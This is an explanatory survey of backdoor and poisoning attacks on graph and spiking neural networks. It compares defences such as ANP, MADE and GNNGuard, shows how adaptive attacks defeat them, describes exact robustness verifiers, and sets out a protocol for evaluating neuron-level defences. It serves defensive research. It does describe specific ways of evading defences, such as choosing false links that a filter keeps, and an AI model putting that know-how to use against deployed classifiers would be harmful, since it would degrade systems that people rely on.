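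Something similar may have happened in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate by pulses over time. *BadSNN* (2026) describes a backdoor in spiking networks for image recognition. The attacker trains the same neurons to work in both a normal spiking regime and a malicious one, instead of teaching the network to recognise a visible pattern. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), a method from image recognition, weakened the three older backdoors in the comparison but failed against BadSNN on all three datasets. The paper attributes this to backdoor neurons being entangled with clean ones, so pruning cannot remove the backdoor without ruining normal performance.

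Changing the shared neurons' weights can work better than removing them. Training the backdoored network to imitate a clean one reduced the attack's success rate to 10% on one dataset and 7% on another, though it remained at 82% on CIFAR-10. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since pruning could have failed because ANP chose the wrong neurons.

The amount of pruning also matters in such comparisons. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), who also study spiking networks, prune about 1% of a layer at a time and stop once clean accuracy has fallen by 4 percentage points. Applied to the molecule generator's validity, that rule would have stopped the pruning between 20% and 30%, when more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

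### Pruning neurons or masking edges

ANP has also been tried on GNNs, and this may be the closest published test of removing sensitive neurons from them. However, ANP treats a neuron as sensitive when a small, deliberately harmful change to the weights makes the backdoored model give the attacker's label even for clean inputs. It does not measure how much an attack on the graph changes a neuron's activation.

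Lin, Li and Wang (2024), in *MADE*, compared ANP with their own defence, which masks edges. They used three types of GNN, and the attacker had altered 10% of the training data. The average attack success rates were:

| Dataset | What the GNN classifies | No defence | ANP | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | Molecules | 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| PROTEINS | Proteins | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cora | Papers | 90.3% | 52.3% | 1.7% |
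| PubMed | Papers | 82.6% | 76.3% | 3.3% |
| Flickr | Images linked in a network | 85.3% | 27.2% | 0.3% |

ANP barely helped models that classify whole graphs. It was more effective for those that classify single nodes, especially on Flickr, and average clean accuracy on Cora fell only from 80.4% to 79.0%. More aggressive pruning might have removed more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy further.

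The averages also don't show an odd result on OGBN-Arxiv, where the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time against an undefended GAT but 48% of the time after ANP. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't reliably measure how much of a backdoor ANP removed.

MADE reduces the trigger's influence before it reaches the neurons. It first looks for suspicious training graphs by measuring the average similarity of linked nodes, which in the AIDS data was 0.98 for clean graphs and 0.85 for graphs with a trigger. It also treats graphs that the model learns unusually easily as suspicious.

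For whole-graph classification, the model then learns to score how well each node fits in with its neighbours. Links between the 90% of nodes with the best scores keep their full weight. MADE multiplies the weight of each remaining link by the learned similarity of the two nodes it joins, so a link with a similarity of 0.1 carries a tenth of its usual signal. During training, the model learns to stop giving the attacker's label to suspicious graphs while still classifying clean ones correctly.

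Weakening a link to the trigger makes d smaller in the formula for a neuron's change, which reduces the disturbance to every neuron that would respond to the trigger. The defender does not need to know which neurons those are, or whether they also do normal work. The defence in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) also acts on the graph, removing the edges that seem most likely to make the model unreliable. It helped most when the attacker had changed many edges.

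ANP and MADE are not fully comparable, because ANP repairs a finished model and needs some clean data, whereas MADE controls the whole training process and needs only the poisoned training set. Masking with MADE also lowered average clean accuracy on Cora from 80.4% to 76.4%. Most of that loss came from one architecture, GraphSAGE, whose accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.9%.

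## Would the protection survive an attacker who knows about it?

Earlier GNN defences mostly failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed such attacks against seven popular defences. Measured robustness was about 40% lower on average than under standard attacks, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. None of the seven protects a chosen set of neurons, but a defence that did would also have to withstand adaptive attacks.

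### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work and chose seven before running any experiments, so they could not pick easy targets. For the standard attacks, they planned the edge changes against an ordinary GCN and gave the altered graph to the defended model. For the adaptive attacks, they assumed the attacker knew everything about the defended model, including its weights. They also tuned the defences and the GCN to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on unaltered graphs.

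The experiments covered evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of the edges, and attacks on single nodes could change up to twice as many links as the target had. For attacks on the whole test set, the researchers combined results across budgets by measuring how far accuracy stayed above that of a network that ignores the graph, because below that level a user would do better to discard the edges.

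One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, uses the deletion rule of Wu, Wang and colleagues, which removes edges between papers with too few words in common. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around it by adding only false links that the rule would not delete. They developed a first version of this attack in about half an hour. They also tested a similar rule on a citation network of 169,000 papers, where it gave some protection against a standard attack. Under an adaptive attack, however, the GNN with this rule was slightly less accurate than an undefended one.

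SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, which filters out many of Nettack's false links. The adaptive attack uses links that the simplification will keep, and these mostly involve well-connected papers. The attackers changed 5% of the edges under evasion and 2.5% under poisoning, and accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% in one case and 9% in the other. SVD-GCN's developers had tried their own adaptive attack, which did less damage, so a poorly designed adaptive attack can also make a defence look too strong.

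RGCN is the closest of the seven defenses to neuron-level protection. It gives each activation a variance as well as an average value and reduces the influence of activations with high variance. An attack that followed the derivatives of the defended model was effective without special techniques.

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also found RGCN weak. These are average error rates on the three citation networks:

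| Model | One changed edge | Five changed edges |
|---|---|---|
| Four undefended GNNs | 27.8% | 52.2% |
| RGCN | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| GCORN | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

GCORN, which keeps neurons' weight vectors nearly perpendicular, held up better. However, the second most effective attack on it was the simple baseline that uses no model, so the more sophisticated attacks may have failed to exploit its weaknesses. Ngo and colleagues tried an adaptive version of one attack, PR-BCD, and found little difference, but they chose not to test attacks designed to defeat a particular defence's mechanism.

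GNNGuard's low error rates may therefore not hold against an attacker who knows about it. When Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attacks to GNNGuard, the most effective ones deleted more links and added more links between papers with similar words, which its filter is less likely to remove.

### Going around the protected neurons

An attacker can get around protected neurons in the same way, by choosing links that act through other neurons. In this invented example, the true class leads by 0.9 at the target paper. The attacker can add one link, either to paper F or to paper G, and the hidden layer has three neurons. The table shows how much each link would change the lead through each neuron:

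| False link | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total | Total if neuron 1 cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To F | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| To G | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.0 |

Either link alone flips the undefended model's prediction. A standard attack picks F because it does more harm. If the three neurons have equal influence on the lead, σ then ranks neuron 1 as by far the most sensitive. Holding neuron 1 constant defeats this attack completely, but an attacker who knows about the protection picks G, which still flips the prediction through neurons 2 and 3.

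A researcher who had ranked the neurons under an attack that uses G would have protected neuron 2 instead. In the late layers of image networks, which neurons were sensitive depended on the attack. Nobody has tested whether this is also true of GNNs, but the attacks on SVD-GCN and GNNGuard targeted different kinds of edges from those on a GCN, and different edges will generally affect different neurons.

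An attacker also has many possible links to choose from in a graph. On Cora, one false link can go to any of about 2,700 papers, and the attacker needs only one paper whose words barely change the protected neurons' activations but shift the other neurons' activations in a harmful direction.

A simple way to search for such a link is the greedy brute-force attack that Mujkanovic and colleagues used on single nodes. It runs the defended model once for each possible edge change at the target and its direct neighbours, keeps the most harmful change, and repeats until the budget runs out. For a Cora paper with four links, each changed edge takes about 13,500 runs, which is feasible for a small GCN.

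Brute force needs no derivatives, which matters if a defence holds neurons at fixed values. The derivative through a fixed neuron is zero, so an attack that relies on derivatives may have nothing to guide it. Mujkanovic and colleagues handled similar problems by removing or replacing the component that caused them while searching for an attack, then restoring it to measure the damage.

### Proving that no attack exists

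Even a brute-force attack can miss edges that work only in combination, because it chooses one edge at a time. In an earlier example, the first false link raised a neuron's input only to zero, and a second was needed to switch the neuron on. A greedy attacker might find no benefit in the first link and never add the second.

Exact verification avoids this problem by proving whether any permitted change can alter a prediction. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduces GNNEV, a verifier that expresses this question as equations and inequalities. Each edge that the attacker may change becomes a yes-or-no variable, and the budget limits how many can be "yes". Other variables represent the GNN's activations and must match what it would compute. The final condition requires another class to score at least as high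 as the predicted one. Any values that meet every condition describe a successful attack, and if the solver proves that none exist, the prediction is safe against every change within the budget.

GNNEV narrows the search by calculating the range each value can take. Suppose a neuron adds up contributions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 from five neighbours, and the attacker can delete two links. The total starts at 2.5 and cannot fall below 1.0. The solver first models only the last layer and lets its inputs take any values within their ranges. If this looser problem has no solution, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, GNNEV adds the previous layer and tries again.

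These ranges could be useful for studying sensitive neurons because they bound how far a neuron can move under every permitted attack, while σ describes only the attacks a researcher tried. But they can be much wider than the neuron's actual movement. For a three-layer GNN on Cora that averages over neighbours, with one deletion allowed, the average range of a neuron's input grew from 0.42 in the first layer to 41.6 in the third.

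Liu and colleagues also used GNNEV to find weaknesses in GNNs that average over neighbours. On a fraud-detection dataset of Amazon users, changing the username length to between 1 and 10 altered 29.1% of the predictions. Across the Amazon data and a similar dataset from Yelp, changing one feature within the range seen in the data could cause errors in up to 75.8% of cases. On MUTAG, adding or deleting one bond produced false positives in 12.7% of cases, although such changes can easily make a molecule chemically invalid.

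GNNs that add up their neighbours' values were fragile on MUTAG too. The table shows how many predictions GNNEV could settle within five minutes each, when the attacker could only delete edges:

| Dataset | Deletions allowed | Settled | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 1 | 188 | 6 |
| | 5 | 148 | 4 |
| ENZYMES (600 proteins) | 1 | 600 | 582 |
| | 2 | 495 | 399 |
| | 5 | 152 | 43 |

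Deleting one bond could thus change the prediction for 182 of the 188 molecules. (For the proteins, which have six classes, this test considered only one wrong class each, so the last column overstates their safety.)

The table also shows how quickly the problem becomes harder, mainly as the attacker is allowed to change more edges. There are about 1.2 quadrillion ways to change five of the 2,707 possible links at one Cora paper. In their tests of added links, Liu and colleagues therefore allowed only one randomly chosen new link per node in the citation and fraud networks. A proof under that restriction gives little assurance against an attacker who can link to any paper, and added links do most of the damage in standard attacks.

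Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) describe a newer verifier, RobLight, in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*. RobLight is more than ten times faster and handles four layers instead of three. It first runs a quick check using the ranges. If that is inconclusive, it checks the graph both with and without one uncertain edge. In the worst case, each additional changeable edge doubles the work.

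RobLight can also calculate exactly how many changes a prediction withstands. For a four-layer GNN on Cora, deleting one citation could change the predictions for 580 of the 2,708 papers, while 1,447 predictions stayed the same however many citations were deleted. The program could not settle 17 cases in ten minutes. Unlike GNNEV, RobLight does not cover changes to features.

Both tools assume fixed weights, so they cover evasion but not poisoning. If a neuron-level defence only changes the weights, the tools could check the resulting model directly, provided it sums, averages or takes the maximum over neighbours. If a defence resets neurons while the model runs, the tools would need extra conditions to describe the resets.

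### How to test a neuron-level defence

For most models, a good test must combine several attacks with careful comparisons. Suppose a researcher trains a GCN with 64 hidden neurons on Cora and wants to protect the six most sensitive. Evasion would be the easiest attack to start with, because poisoning would also require a comparison with networks retrained on clean data.

The researcher could rank the neurons by σ under Nettack, using one set of target papers, and then test the protected model on other papers with different attacks. Testing only with Nettack could make a defence against one attack look like general robustness. The other attacks should include very simple ones. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a baseline attack that uses no model was the most effective against GRAND, another defence, in 26 of 30 tests. FGA was the second-best attack on undefended models in the citation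 networks but the second-worst on a defence called GCN-GARNET. A target should count as safe only if it survives all the attacks.

Next, the researcher should protect six randomly chosen neurons by the same method, and repeat this with different random sets. Many kinds of constraint make a network more robust, so an improvement over the undefended GCN would not show that choosing the sensitive neurons mattered. If the choice made no difference, protecting the sensitive neurons would beat all of 19 random sets only about 5% of the time.

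A third version would protect the six most important neurons, ranked by how much they contribute to the class scores on clean data. If this works equally well, measuring sensitivity was unnecessary, because the defender could have chosen suitable neurons without running an attack. The important neurons may overlap with the sensitive ones, so the researcher should report how many neurons are in both sets.

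All these versions should have about the same clean accuracy, which the researcher can achieve by adjusting the strength of the protection. Otherwise, a model could look robust because it makes little use of the graph. In an extreme case from the benchmark, GNNGuard removed every edge from Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, so no edge attack caused an error. It would help to include a network that ignores the graph, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did. The undefended GCN needs the same tuning as the others, because a badly tuned baseline can make a defence look better than it is. For GIN under one poisoning attack, tuning changed the error rate by an average of 15 percentage points.

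The researcher then has to repeat the whole comparison with different random starting weights, ranking the neurons again each time, because one good result could be luck. Suppose accuracy under attack in three networks is 58%, 66% and 61% with the sensitive neurons protected, and 56%, 63% and 59% with random neurons protected. The networks differ by up to 8 points, but protecting the sensitive neurons rather than random ones adds 2 or 3 points every time. The researcher can see this small effect by comparing versions that share the same starting weights.

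Finally, the researcher should attack each version knowing which neurons it protects, using both a brute-force attack and one based on derivatives. Without this step, a defence that only diverts the damage to other neurons could appear to have removed it. The researcher should attack the undefended GCN just as thoroughly.

Recording the activations during the adaptive attack would help explain any failure of the protection. If the protected neurons' activations barely change but the errors return, the attack is working through the other neurons. The researcher could then rank the neurons again under the new attack, protect the new top six as well, and count the rounds needed to stop the attack. If it stops only when most of the 64 neurons are protected, the vulnerability was not confined to a few.
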